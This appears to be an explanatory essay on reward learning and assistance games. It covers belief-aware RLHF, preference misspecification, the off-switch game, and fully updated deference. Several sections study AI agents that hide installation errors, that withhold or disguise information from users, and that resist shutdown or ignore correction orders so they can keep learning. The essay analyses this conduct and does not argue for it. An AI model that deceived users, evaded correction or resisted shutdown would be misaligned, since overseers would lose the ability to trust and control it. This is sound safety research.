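The evaluators who approved of the hovering robot hand mistakenly thought it had grasped the object, so their approval still showed that they wanted a grasp. A learner that knew what they believed could credit the approval to grasping and stop rewarding the hover. Lang and colleagues worked out the limits of this correction, and Lang and Forré later tried to make it practical.

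### Reading feedback through beliefs

The repaired version of RLHF treats the evaluator's choices as judgments of what they think happened, whereas standard RLHF treats them as judgments of what actually happened. It replaces the true return G in the comparison formula with B·G, the return the evaluator expects from each log under their belief B. Unlimited comparisons reveal B·G up to a constant. If the learner also knows B, it can try to recover G from B·G.

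Sometimes a learner can't correct for what the evaluator missed or misjudged. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether the agent showed errors or hid them. Suppose an evaluator who sees a success thinks the two are equally likely and values both at 11. They rate the log at 11, but they would give it the same rating if they valued one at 1 and the other at 21, or one at −89 and the other at 111. If the learner settles on 21 for a success with errors hidden, it will train the agent to hide errors, even though its model of the evaluator is exactly right.

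Lang and colleagues use "ambiguity" for what the feedback leaves undetermined, and write it as ker B ∩ im Γ. B is a table of the evaluator's beliefs, with a row for each log and a column for each course of events. Its kernel, ker B, contains every change to G that averages out to zero in every row, such as adding 10 to one kind of success and subtracting 10 from the other. Γ adds up the rewards of individual states, with any discounting, to give a return. Its image, im Γ, contains every return function that a reward function can produce. The feedback fails to rule out a change to G only if the change belongs to both sets.

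The second condition can remove the problem entirely. Suppose a resident knows from the heating bill that the house was warm for one of two hours, but not which one. The bill is the same whichever hour was warm, so raising the value of one order and lowering the value of the other by a suitable amount would leave every rating unchanged. But no reward function could produce that change. Each order has one warm hour and one cold hour, so without discounting, any reward for warm and cold hours gives both orders the same total. The ambiguity is therefore zero, which means the feedback determines the returns.

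Lang and colleagues tried the repair on their two software examples, using a synthetic evaluator whose beliefs the learner knew exactly:

| Example | Evaluator's belief about a quiet log | Standard RLHF selects | Belief-aware RLHF selects | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success | 50% sure it hides a failure | Errors hidden | Errors hidden | Errors shown |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success | 90% sure it hides a failure | Errors shown | Stop | Stop |
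| NumPy | 90% sure NumPy is installed | Stop | Normal installation | Normal installation |
| NumPy | 10% sure NumPy is installed | Verbose installation | Normal installation | Normal installation |

The repair worked in three cases out of four, but Lang and colleagues attribute the CUDA success to luck, since the feedback there still left the returns ambiguous. The NumPy results are better evidence because the feedback in that example leaves no ambiguity. Where ambiguity remains, knowing the evaluator's beliefs can even make the outcome worse. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does. They suggest looking for learners that act conservatively when several return functions fit.

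Nobody will know an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that, if there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. The errors in the returns can be larger when the evaluator's beliefs barely distinguish one outcome from another. For example, suppose outcome X is worth 10 more than outcome Y. The evaluator is 90% sure of X after reading one log and 90% sure of Y after reading another, so their ratings differ by 8. A learner that assumes they are 88% sure infers a difference of 8/(0.88 − 0.12), or about 10.5. But if the evaluator is only 51% sure each time, the ratings differ by 0.2, and a learner that assumes 50.5% infers a difference of 0.2/(0.505 − 0.495), or 20.

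### Features instead of full histories

Lang and Forré give the table a column for each feature a person cares about, instead of one for each possible course of events. The return is the sum, over all features, of the amount present times how much the person likes that feature. The feedback is the same sum calculated with the amounts the person believes are present.

In their simplest example, a storyteller wants to learn what a child called Alice enjoys. She rates four stories:

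| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 together imply that she values non-linear storytelling at 2 and moral lessons at −1. The other two stories then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. Four ratings are enough to predict her opinion of any story if she cares only about these four features.

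The evaluator's beliefs start to matter when they make mistakes. Suppose a code reviewer values working code at 1 and a security flaw at −3, but overlooks the flaw in one program and rates it 1. If the reviewer never notices a flaw in any program, no rating depends on their opinion of flaws, and even a return function that rewards flaws fits the feedback perfectly. If they spot the flaw in a second program and rate it −2, a learner that accounts for the reviewer's beliefs can compare this with the 1 they gave to code they thought was clean, and infer that a flaw is worth −3. A learner that ignored beliefs would see two equally flawed programs rated 1 and −2. If it knew the value of working code from other examples, it would fit the average of −0.5 and penalise flaws half as much as it should.

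Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity. This requires evaluators to notice each kind of flaw sometimes, though not every time, unless the designers have other information about what the evaluators want. For instance, if the storyteller already knew that Alice likes scariness exactly as much as she dislikes moral lessons, story 3 would be unnecessary.

The learner's model also doesn't have to use the evaluator's own concepts. It only has to cover the true model, meaning that it can reproduce both the evaluator's feedback and their true returns for any tastes they might have. If a covering model is complete, it leads to the correct returns. But a broader model may leave more undetermined. In Lang and Forré's example, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid to press a button, watched by an evaluator who can't see the hand's vertical position. A model that gives every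 position its own reward covers the evaluator's model, but it could reward pressing in one place and penalise pressing in the mirror-image place without changing any feedback. Assuming that mirror-image positions have equal value removes the ambiguity.

For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré propose taking the features from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. Research on such networks suggests that many human concepts correspond to directions in their internal activity, so a weighted sum of that activity might represent what a person values. The procedure would be:

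1. Show the network what the evaluator saw, and restrict it to the evaluator's level of understanding.
2. Find weights on its internal activity that predict the evaluator's feedback.
3. Apply the same weights to the unrestricted network as it reads everything that happened, and train the policy on the resulting scores.

Lang and Forré call giving the network the evaluator's blind spots "the most speculative part of our proposal". If the evaluator only lacks information, designers can withhold the same information from the network. If the evaluator lacks competence, designers could prompt or fine-tune the network to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, weaker version of the network. But a network's internal activity sometimes distinguishes true statements from false ones even when its output is false. A prompt might therefore change what the network writes without removing its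 knowledge of a flaw, and the learner would credit the evaluator with noticing a flaw they had missed.

The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the proposal. The proposal's main attraction is that nobody would have to write out the evaluator's beliefs by hand, a step that Li and colleagues thought would not carry over to open-ended tasks.

### Separating wants from biases

So far, we have assumed that the evaluator may be wrong about what happened but, apart from random slips, chooses sensibly given what they believe. Real people also have biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a learner can't separate people's biases from what they want by observing their behaviour alone.

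They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is the rule, rational or not, that turns wants into behaviour. The learner observes only the result, the policy p(R). Suppose a resident turns the heater up to 74°F every evening. All of these explanations fit:

- They like 74°F and act accordingly.
- They have no preference and turn the dial out of habit.
- They hate 74°F and always choose what they like least.

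More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation. A complaint about the heat is also behaviour, and someone who always acts against their own wishes would complain when they were comfortable.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not rule out useless explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Such a program needs only one more short step, applying the planner to the reward, to produce the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. Some useless explanations are almost that simple. Given the policy, it takes very little extra code to define a planner that follows it whatever the person wants. Negating both the planner and the reward of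 the sensible explanation also adds very little code, so the hypothesis that people want the opposite of what they seem to want, and consistently fail to get it, is about as simple as the sensible one.

They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the useless ones, because it must include many facts about human error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. To work out what a box of chocolates was worth to someone, a learner would need to know how much the number had shifted their bid, and why the shift was larger for chocolate than for wine. This claim about complexity is a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation, but the result about reversed wants doesn't depend on it.

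Armstrong and Mindermann propose building in assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and a learner can't get them from observation. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they presumably share some of these assumptions. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) favour resource rationality, the assumption that people make good use of limited time and thinking power. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered the same idea and expected it to be extremely difficult to apply. They also objected that one version, which treats biases as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced, assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

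Boltzmann rationality is a normative assumption too, and it rules out the resident who always chooses what they like least. The theorem therefore shows that RLHF and assistance games need an assumption about human error that behavioural data alone can't justify, but it doesn't show that either approach must fail.

### When the human model is slightly wrong

Any tractable assumption will be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied how much such errors distort the inferred reward. They measure the difference between two reward functions by comparing how the functions rank policies, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones.

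Getting β wrong does no harm under Boltzmann rationality, because it doesn't change the ranking of policies. Other errors can be serious even when small. Skalse and Abate prove that, whenever behaviour depends continuously on reward, two reward functions can rank policies in nearly opposite ways and still predict almost the same behaviour. For example, a resident who chooses 70°F over 68°F 50.1% of the time slightly prefers 70°F, but a learner whose human model is off by 0.2 percentage points may conclude that the resident prefers 68°F.

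That mistake would do the resident almost no harm, since they hardly care. The scale doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so the theorem on its own doesn't show that small modelling errors lead to large losses. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their measure is demanding and that a different one might allow weaker guarantees.

Their result about discounting is harder to dismiss. Suppose a homeowner who discounts next year's rewards by a factor of 0.90 insulates the house. A learner that assumes 0.91 could infer that insulation costs them 90 this year and brings a benefit of 99.4 next year. At 0.91 this is a net gain of 0.45, which explains the choice. At the homeowner's real discount factor, the same numbers give a net loss of 0.54, so the inferred reward ranks insulating below doing nothing. Skalse and Abate prove that, however small the difference between the two factors, some reward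 functions lead to large errors of this kind. The same is true if the learner is slightly wrong about what each action leads to. Estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, so this kind of error is likely in practice.

These theorems concern the worst case, unlike the result by Lang and colleagues, which fixes the evaluator's beliefs, assumes the choice rule is correct and requires zero ambiguity. Ruling out some reward functions in advance might restore a guarantee, as long as the true one isn't among them. There is also some encouraging evidence from less extreme cases. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate point out that the large errors in the *Human irrationality* experiments shrank as the human model improved. But they also report that Shah and colleagues had significant practical difficulties in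 2019 when they tried to learn the human model from data, separately from the reward.

### People who are still learning what they like

A choice can also mislead a learner because the person doesn't yet know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* models this with a standard bandit problem, in which each of four options gives a reward of 1 with a fixed but unknown probability and 0 otherwise. In each of 50 rounds, the person suggests an option and the robot decides which one to take. The person then sees the reward, but the robot never does, so it can learn only from the person's suggestions.

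The researchers trained robots to help several kinds of simulated learner, and compared the total reward with what each learner earned alone:

| How the simulated person learns | Change if the robot has the correct model | Change if the robot assumes they already know their preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the option with the best results so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a reward, switches after none | +3.75 | −1.97 |
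| Picks each option as often as they think it is the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out to be good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A robot with the wrong model did harm in every case but one, because the person and the robot can reinforce each other's mistakes. For example, a customer might try a new dish on a night when the kitchen is having problems, then go back to their usual order. A robot that takes orders as evidence of settled preferences soon starts ordering the usual dish automatically. The customer never tries the new one again, so they keep asking for the usual, which makes the robot more confident. In a similar setting with two options, the pair can provably get stuck on the worse one permanently.

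A robot with the correct model can do some of the exploring itself. In a variant where the robot either chose an option or let the person choose, it first tried the options evenly so the person could find out what they liked. It then watched what the person picked and spent the remaining rounds on the apparent favourite.

The person who switches options after every failure never settles on one when left alone, but was the easiest to help. The robot can infer from each move whether the last option was rewarded, so it can learn almost as if it saw the rewards itself. Together, the person and the robot lost only 3.5 relative to always taking the best option, compared with 3.2 for the best unaided learner.

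The robot also needs a reasonably good model of how the person learns. The person in the first row of the table benefited only from a robot that modelled them correctly. But a robot built for that person also improved the results of the people in the next three rows, so an inexact model can still be useful. The researchers leave it to future work to test how well the results carry over to real people.

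### What if there is no fixed reward to find?

The customer in the bandit problem has stable tastes and only needs to discover them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people often have no such tastes to discover. They argue that reward learning assumes preferences don't change, don't depend on context or on other people, and are complete, meaning that a person can rank any two options or is indifferent between them. Someone deciding between a job abroad and staying near their elderly parents may have no ranking at first. They construct one by thinking about ambition, duty and family, and might construct a different one next year. If a learner asks for a comparison before they have done this, it would be a mistake to treat the answer as a measurement of a preference that already existed.

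Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that reward learning suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values on a single scale. They think a general-purpose assistant should instead follow standards for a good assistant that the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

An AI system can also change people's preferences, which *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies. Suppose a thermostat keeps the house at 66°F all winter, and a resident who used to prefer 70°F gets used to 66°F and comes to prefer it. The setting satisfies the resident's new preference but not the old one. The standard assistance game fixes θ at the start, so it can't represent this change. An AI that assumed a fixed θ would take the resident's later choices as evidence that they had preferred 66°F all along.

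One reply is that only the simplest version of the game, which Hadfield-Menell described as a base case, has fixed preferences. Designers could make the resident's current taste part of the state and let it change. But the reward would then have to cover the change itself, and somebody would have to decide whether getting used to a colder house is good, bad or neutral. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest testing for manipulation by checking whether the AI pushes people into situations where they act badly by their own reward function. The thermostat fails if the resident's original preference counts and passes if the new one does, so the test doesn't settle whether the thermostat manipulated the resident.

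Some of the other objections are easier to meet. Ordinary reward functions can't express every preference about how events unfold over time, but Lang and Forré's returns apply to whole courses of events and needn't be sums of rewards for individual steps. These returns still assign a single number to each course of events, so they don't help with the person who can't yet rank the job abroad against staying at home. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing such cases with ranges or several values.

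If agreed standards replaced preferences, an AI would still have to learn from fallible people. It would need human judgements to learn what a good assistant does in a particular case, and people would base those judgements on what they saw and understood.

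## Would an assistance-game AI be open with people and accept being switched off?

An assistance-game AI's reward depends on how things actually turn out for the person, so it gains nothing by looking good. In the simplest games, where the person sees whatever the AI sees, makes no mistakes and plays only one round, the AI would never mislead anyone and would let people switch it off. Researchers have since relaxed each of these conditions and found that neither conclusion always holds.

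### When the best assistant reveals its errors

In the CUDA example, RLHF rewarded an agent for hiding a failed installation. Emmons and colleagues tested the claim about honesty with a variant in which the assistant works on a remote machine that keeps no log by default. The assistant can try to install CUDA without a log, or turn logging on first so that the person sees whether the installation worked. Either way, the installation succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Not running it is worth 0.

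Without a log, running the experiment is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing and both players get 0. With a log, the person runs the experiment only when the installation has succeeded, which is worth 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on and reveals its failures. In this game the person uses the log to decide whether to run the experiment, and the assistant shares the consequences, whereas under RLHF the person used the log only to grade the agent.

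Emmons and colleagues define observation interference as taking an action when another would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the person strictly more information. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing the true state, for example by blotting out a few lines. They prove that if the person sees everything the assistant sees, some optimal policy pair involves no interference.

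### Withholding information to help

The result changes once the assistant knows something that the person doesn't. Suppose someone asks for a list of CUDA versions. Six are available, but only two work with the other software on the machine. The assistant knows which two but can't tell the person. It can only remove entries from the list. With the full list, the person has one chance in three of picking a version that works. If the assistant removes the four that don't work, the person is certain to pick one that does. In games like this, every optimal pair of policies for the person and the assistant requires the assistant to hide entries.

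Whether a shortened list gives the person less information than the full one depends on what they know about the assistant. By itself, the shortened list is less informative, but someone who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions can learn from it which versions work, which they could not have learned from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal policy pair in which the assistant's policy does not interfere in this sense.

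An assistant may also withhold information to find out what the person wants. In another of their examples, someone has to choose one of two computers in a cluster. They care a great deal whether a machine is optimised for graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and slightly whether the CPUs come from AMD or Intel. The assistant doesn't know these preferences, and it will later have to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for them. Both computers available now are CPU machines, so if the assistant displays them accurately, the person's choice will reveal only whether they prefer AMD or Intel. If it makes one of them look like a GPU machine, the choice will reveal whether they prefer GPUs or CPUs.

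The person and the assistant could avoid the trick by agreeing on a code in which choosing the first machine means "I prefer GPUs". But the person would then have to ignore which of today's machines they would rather use. It would be simpler for the assistant to ask, but Emmons and colleagues consider an assistant that makes so many decisions that asking each time would be a burden.

The remaining reason to withhold information is that people make mistakes. Suppose someone has to choose between two flags for a command. One flag is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual, which identifies the better flag and gives its value, or a summary, which only identifies it. Someone who reads the summary values the better flag at 4, the average of 1 and 7. If they follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, they choose correctly this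 often:

| | After the summary | After the full manual |
|---|---|---|
| Better flag worth 1 | 98.2% | 73.1% |
| Better flag worth 7 | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| Average reward | 3.93 | 3.86 |

The averages are 4σ(4) for the summary and [σ(1) + 7σ(7)]/2 for the manual. Under this rule, people become careless when they know little is at stake. With the summary, they don't know the stakes, so they take the same care each time and, in this case, lose less overall.

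The advantage is small and depends on the numbers. With β = 0.1, which describes a much more erratic person, the manual gives 2.60 and the summary 2.39, because knowing when the stakes are high now matters more. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every β there is some game in which the best assistant withholds information from a person with that β, but they don't show that withholding it usually helps people who make mistakes.

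### What communication can fix

If the assistant can tell the person everything it knows, it no longer needs to edit the list of CUDA versions. In the cluster example, the assistant doesn't know the person's preference, so the person has to tell the assistant. With unlimited communication both ways, there is an optimal policy pair in which the assistant never interferes and the person takes what they see at face value.

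These theorems assume that communicating takes no time or effort and that the recipient understands the messages. Emmons and colleagues expect both assumptions to fail in practice, so they still consider interference relevant to assistants that can send text. The theorems also assume optimal play, so they don't cover the person who makes more mistakes after reading the manual.

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because interference need not give anyone false beliefs. A person who knows the assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs even when the assistant interferes, as can an RLHF evaluator who knows exactly which policy is running. Interference leaves the person less certain, but not wrong on average. They don't need to know the exact policy, as long as they assign calibrated probabilities to the policies the assistant might have.

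In the cluster example, someone who knows the policy realises that the GPU machine on the screen may be a disguised CPU machine, but someone who doesn't know the policy is left with a false belief that the assistant created on purpose. Most people would call that deception, even though it is for that person's benefit.

Emmons and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of interference by simulating a person choosing one of five products. Each product's value was the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person saw one of the numbers for every product, and the assistant saw the other number for some of them. The assistant could only remove products from view. This steered the person away from poor products but wasted what the person knew about the removed ones.

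When the assistant had no private information, each product it removed lowered the average reward. The more it knew, the more products it was worth removing, up to a point. If the person chose almost at random, the best assistant removed four of the five products and so made the choice itself, even though it had less information than the person.

In all these cases, the assistant has exactly the same goal as the person. An outside observer who sees an assistant shorten a list can't tell whether it removed useless entries or embarrassing ones. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when they withhold information and let users override the decision to withhold it.

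### The off-switch game

People also need a way to stop an AI whose behaviour they dislike. The difficulty is that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to stay on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who founded CHAI, puts it this way: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned the problem into a small assistance game. The AI is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the AI has only a probability for each possible value. It has three options:

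- act immediately, bypassing the human, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- defer, by announcing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the AI off

A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise. Deferring is therefore worth U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, or E[max(U, 0)] on average. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, deferring is at least as good as the other two options. It is strictly better if the AI thinks U could be either positive or negative.

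For example, suppose U is +5 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3, because the human allows the action if U is positive and blocks it if U is negative. The AI leaves its switch alone because the human knows whether U is positive and can use that knowledge to decide.

This argument requires the human's decision to depend on U. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would give the AI a random mixture of acting and stopping, which can't have a higher expected value than the better of the two. The AI must also be uncertain about U. An AI that is sure U is +5 gains nothing by waiting, and loses expected value if the human might press the switch by mistake.

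### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε. In the example, deferring is now worth

0.6 × 5 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10 × ε = 3 − 7ε.

This is better than switching off as long as ε is below 3/7 (about 0.43), so an AI this uncertain will defer even to a very unreliable human.

A more confident AI has less reason to defer to a person who makes mistakes. If the probability of +5 is 0.95, acting is worth 4.25 and deferring is worth 4.75 − 5.25ε, so deferring is better only when ε is below about 0.095. The AI rarely needs to be stopped, and each mistaken press of the off switch prevents a good action.

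Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the case where the AI's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v:

advantage of deferring = v × (average slope) − |μ| × P(correction).

The slope measures how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises. A correction is any human decision that overrides what the AI would have done alone. The first term is what the AI gains because corrections depend on U, and the second is what it would lose if they were random. Deferring therefore becomes more attractive as the AI's uncertainty increases, and less attractive as the expected value of the action moves away from zero. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) criticised the assumptions of normal beliefs and Boltzmann choice as unrealistic, and gave a fully game-theoretic analysis.

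Sometimes an AI should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is equipped to decide what to do and the toddler isn't, so a big red off switch would make the journey more dangerous.

Designers could try to make the AI defer more by making it less certain than the evidence justifies. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this strengthened the AI's incentive to defer but made its help less valuable, and the loss was greater when the AI had more actions to choose from. The AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

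Even a small chance that a person will answer wrongly can make asking them worse than acting without asking. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an AI that might book a hotel for someone called Alice. By the AI's estimate, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average, and asking Alice is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. But Alice might mishear the question, or might not admit to herself what she wants. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, the value of asking falls to 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than the value of booking immediately once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

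Neth also separates learning from deferring, which the original paper had treated as closely analogous. An AI can be willing to hear a person's answer but not to follow it. If Alice's answer is wrong 2% of the time, following it is worth about 39.7, less than the 40 from booking immediately. Hearing the answer and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because the AI would book regardless of what Alice said.

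Even the AI's willingness to listen depends on assumptions about how it reasons. The theorem that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update by Bayes' rule. Neth points out that exact updating is computationally intractable, and that an agent with any doubt about its own future updating can sometimes rationally refuse free information. The same is true of agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and some designers might prefer such agents for other reasons.

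### When neither side sees everything

In the original game the human knows U, so the AI may be better at carrying out the action but not at judging it. A more capable AI will often have relevant information that the human lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies this case with a human who makes no mistakes.

In their main example, the human wants to delete some files and the AI has code that might do it. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

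| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks before running the code. On version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so the human agrees. The overall average is 1.

In the best policy pair, the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, while the human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The four outcomes are +3, −1, 0 and +5, for a higher average of 7/4. The AI acts without consulting a perfectly rational human half the time, including one case in which the human would have refused if they had known about the code.

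If the AI could tell the human which type of code it had, the human could make the right decision in all four cases, and always asking would be worth 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that if one player knows everything relevant that the other knows, that player can make every decision without loss. So an AI loses nothing by always deferring to a human who knows everything relevant that it knows, and it doesn't need to defer at all if it already has the human's information.

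Carey and Everitt (2023) prove a related result in *Human Control*. If an AI knows what the human has observed, and some further conditions hold, it will shut down whenever a vigilant human would have asked it to. One of those further conditions is that the human never requests a shutdown when carrying on would be better, which excludes the mistakes in the hotel example.

Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. Garber and colleagues show this with a second version of the file example, which has three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely types of code:

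| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the best AI always asks. The human agrees on version 2.0 and otherwise refuses, for an average payoff of 1. If the human sees the full number, the best AI runs code A without asking and asks only about code B, which raises the average to 4/3. The human can then infer from a request that the code is type B and, being able to distinguish version 1.0 from 1.1, can avoid the loss of 5. If the AI asked about both types, the human couldn't make that inference, and the average would be 7/6.

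Giving the AI less information can also make it defer less. Letting it send more messages can have the same effect if it still can't communicate everything it knows. In an extreme case, adding one possible message turns an AI that always asks into one that almost never does. If the human doesn't consider what a request implies, giving them more information can lower the payoff, so the AI may prefer to keep them less informed.

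In these examples people get better results when the AI asks less, so how often an AI defers is a poor measure of how well it serves them. Garber and colleagues still worry about the loss of deference, because a payoff function may omit some of what people care about. They leave open how often such cases arise naturally.

### Fully updated deference

These games last one round, and the AI can't delay its decision while it gathers evidence elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that an AI with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

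*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows how an AI can come to ignore an order to switch off when the game is repeated. ("Corrigible" describes an AI that lets people correct it or turn it off.) Suppose the game has 100 rounds and the AI has two possible actions. It proposes the bad one, and the human tells it to switch off. The AI would obey if this were the only round, but with 99 left it does better to stay on, do nothing this round and propose the other action in the next. Letting the human say "wait" as well as "off" solves the problem, because a rational human will then say "off" only if neither action is worth taking.

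If feedback has a downside, as in the tea example, the best robot sometimes acts without giving the human a chance to stop it. Freedman and Gleave are somewhat reassured that their disobedient agents mostly pause or behave cautiously, and seldom carry out the plan the human has just rejected.

The more serious version of the problem is called fully updated deference. Its best-known proponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that believes one of three goals is correct and that people know which one. When it starts to pursue the first goal and sees its programmers reach for the off switch, it concludes that the first goal is wrong and that the other two are equally likely.

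Suppose a compromise between those two goals would score 4 out of 10, whichever goal is correct. If the AI shuts down, people will pursue the correct goal themselves, less skilfully, and score 6. Shutting down is better than compromising, which is the original argument for deference. But the AI can also stay on, find out which goal is correct and then pursue it for a score of 10, minus whatever is lost through the delay. If the AI is much more capable than people, this is its best option.

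The same thing happens in the example with U, as the AI becomes more confident that the action is worth +5:

| Probability of +5 | Acting | Deferring to a human who makes no mistakes | Deferring is best if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −1 | 3 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 4.25 | 4.75 | 9.5% |
| 0.999 | 4.985 | 4.995 | 0.2% |

The AI defers to people because it is uncertain about what they want, and learning removes that uncertainty. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist being switched off while it is still uncertain, so that it can act on what it learns later.

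Giving the AI uncertainty that it can never resolve wouldn't make it keep deferring to people, as Arbital explains. The AI defers only if it believes that people's behaviour depends on the correct goal, but then it can learn the goal by watching them. If it believes that it could learn nothing more from observation, it maximises the average over the remaining goals, as if that average were a single fixed goal.

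### What if the AI's model is wrong?

None of this is a problem if the AI is right about what people want. An AI that has correctly worked out someone's goals helps them by ignoring an order they gave by mistake, just as the car does by ignoring the toddler's. The objection matters if the AI can still be wrong however much evidence it gathers.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error could have this effect. An AI can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky route worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky route is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has accidentally reversed a sign, and the AI believes the risky route is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. It then prefers the risky route whatever it learns about θ, and it ignores any order to stop. It therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average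 by 2.5. The other 95% of cases add at most 1.9, because no outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative however the human behaves.

More evidence can't fix this error, because the AI uses evidence only to estimate θ and the error is elsewhere. Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same failure. The theorems about deference assume that the AI's beliefs follow correctly from the evidence, but an off switch is most valuable when something in the design has gone wrong.

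Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this in an exchange published in the Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). To illustrate Yudkowsky's concern, the post describes an AI that is sure people want paperclips and is uncertain only about the colour. The AI asks people their favourite colour, learns that it is red, and fills the universe with red paperclips.

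Russell replied that an AI could reach this state only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero, which would never happen with a sensible prior. An AI with a broad prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep learning. People might also object to the AI staying on to observe, for example if it used scarce resources, so the AI should ask about that too. Russell added that the prior doesn't have to include people's exact goal. If it includes a goal that would give them 99.9% of what they could have had, pursuing that goal would probably be far better than what they could achieve without help.

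Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people currently know how to write down to settle on goals far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that did what people wanted but still didn't let them correct the rule. The post concludes that the disagreement is about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human goals that nobody can correct.

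An assistance-game AI clearly could make a catastrophic mistake in principle. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make, so an AI may never correct a wrong assumption about human error, however much it observes. Russell's 99.9% figure also depends on a nearly right goal leading to a nearly right result, and Skalse and Abate's results on discounting show that a small error in the human model can have a large effect. Both are worst-case results, and they don't show that a carefully designed AI would make a catastrophic mistake. For example, an AI would need a strange model of people to overlook the evidence that they don't want to be killed, and an AI with a long future could spend a long time learning before doing anything drastic.

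Fully updated deference is therefore arguably a problem of wrong priors and wrong human models, not of uncertainty itself. A commenter on Freedman and Gleave's post suggests that designers should look for methods that tolerate errors in the human model, because nobody can eliminate them entirely.

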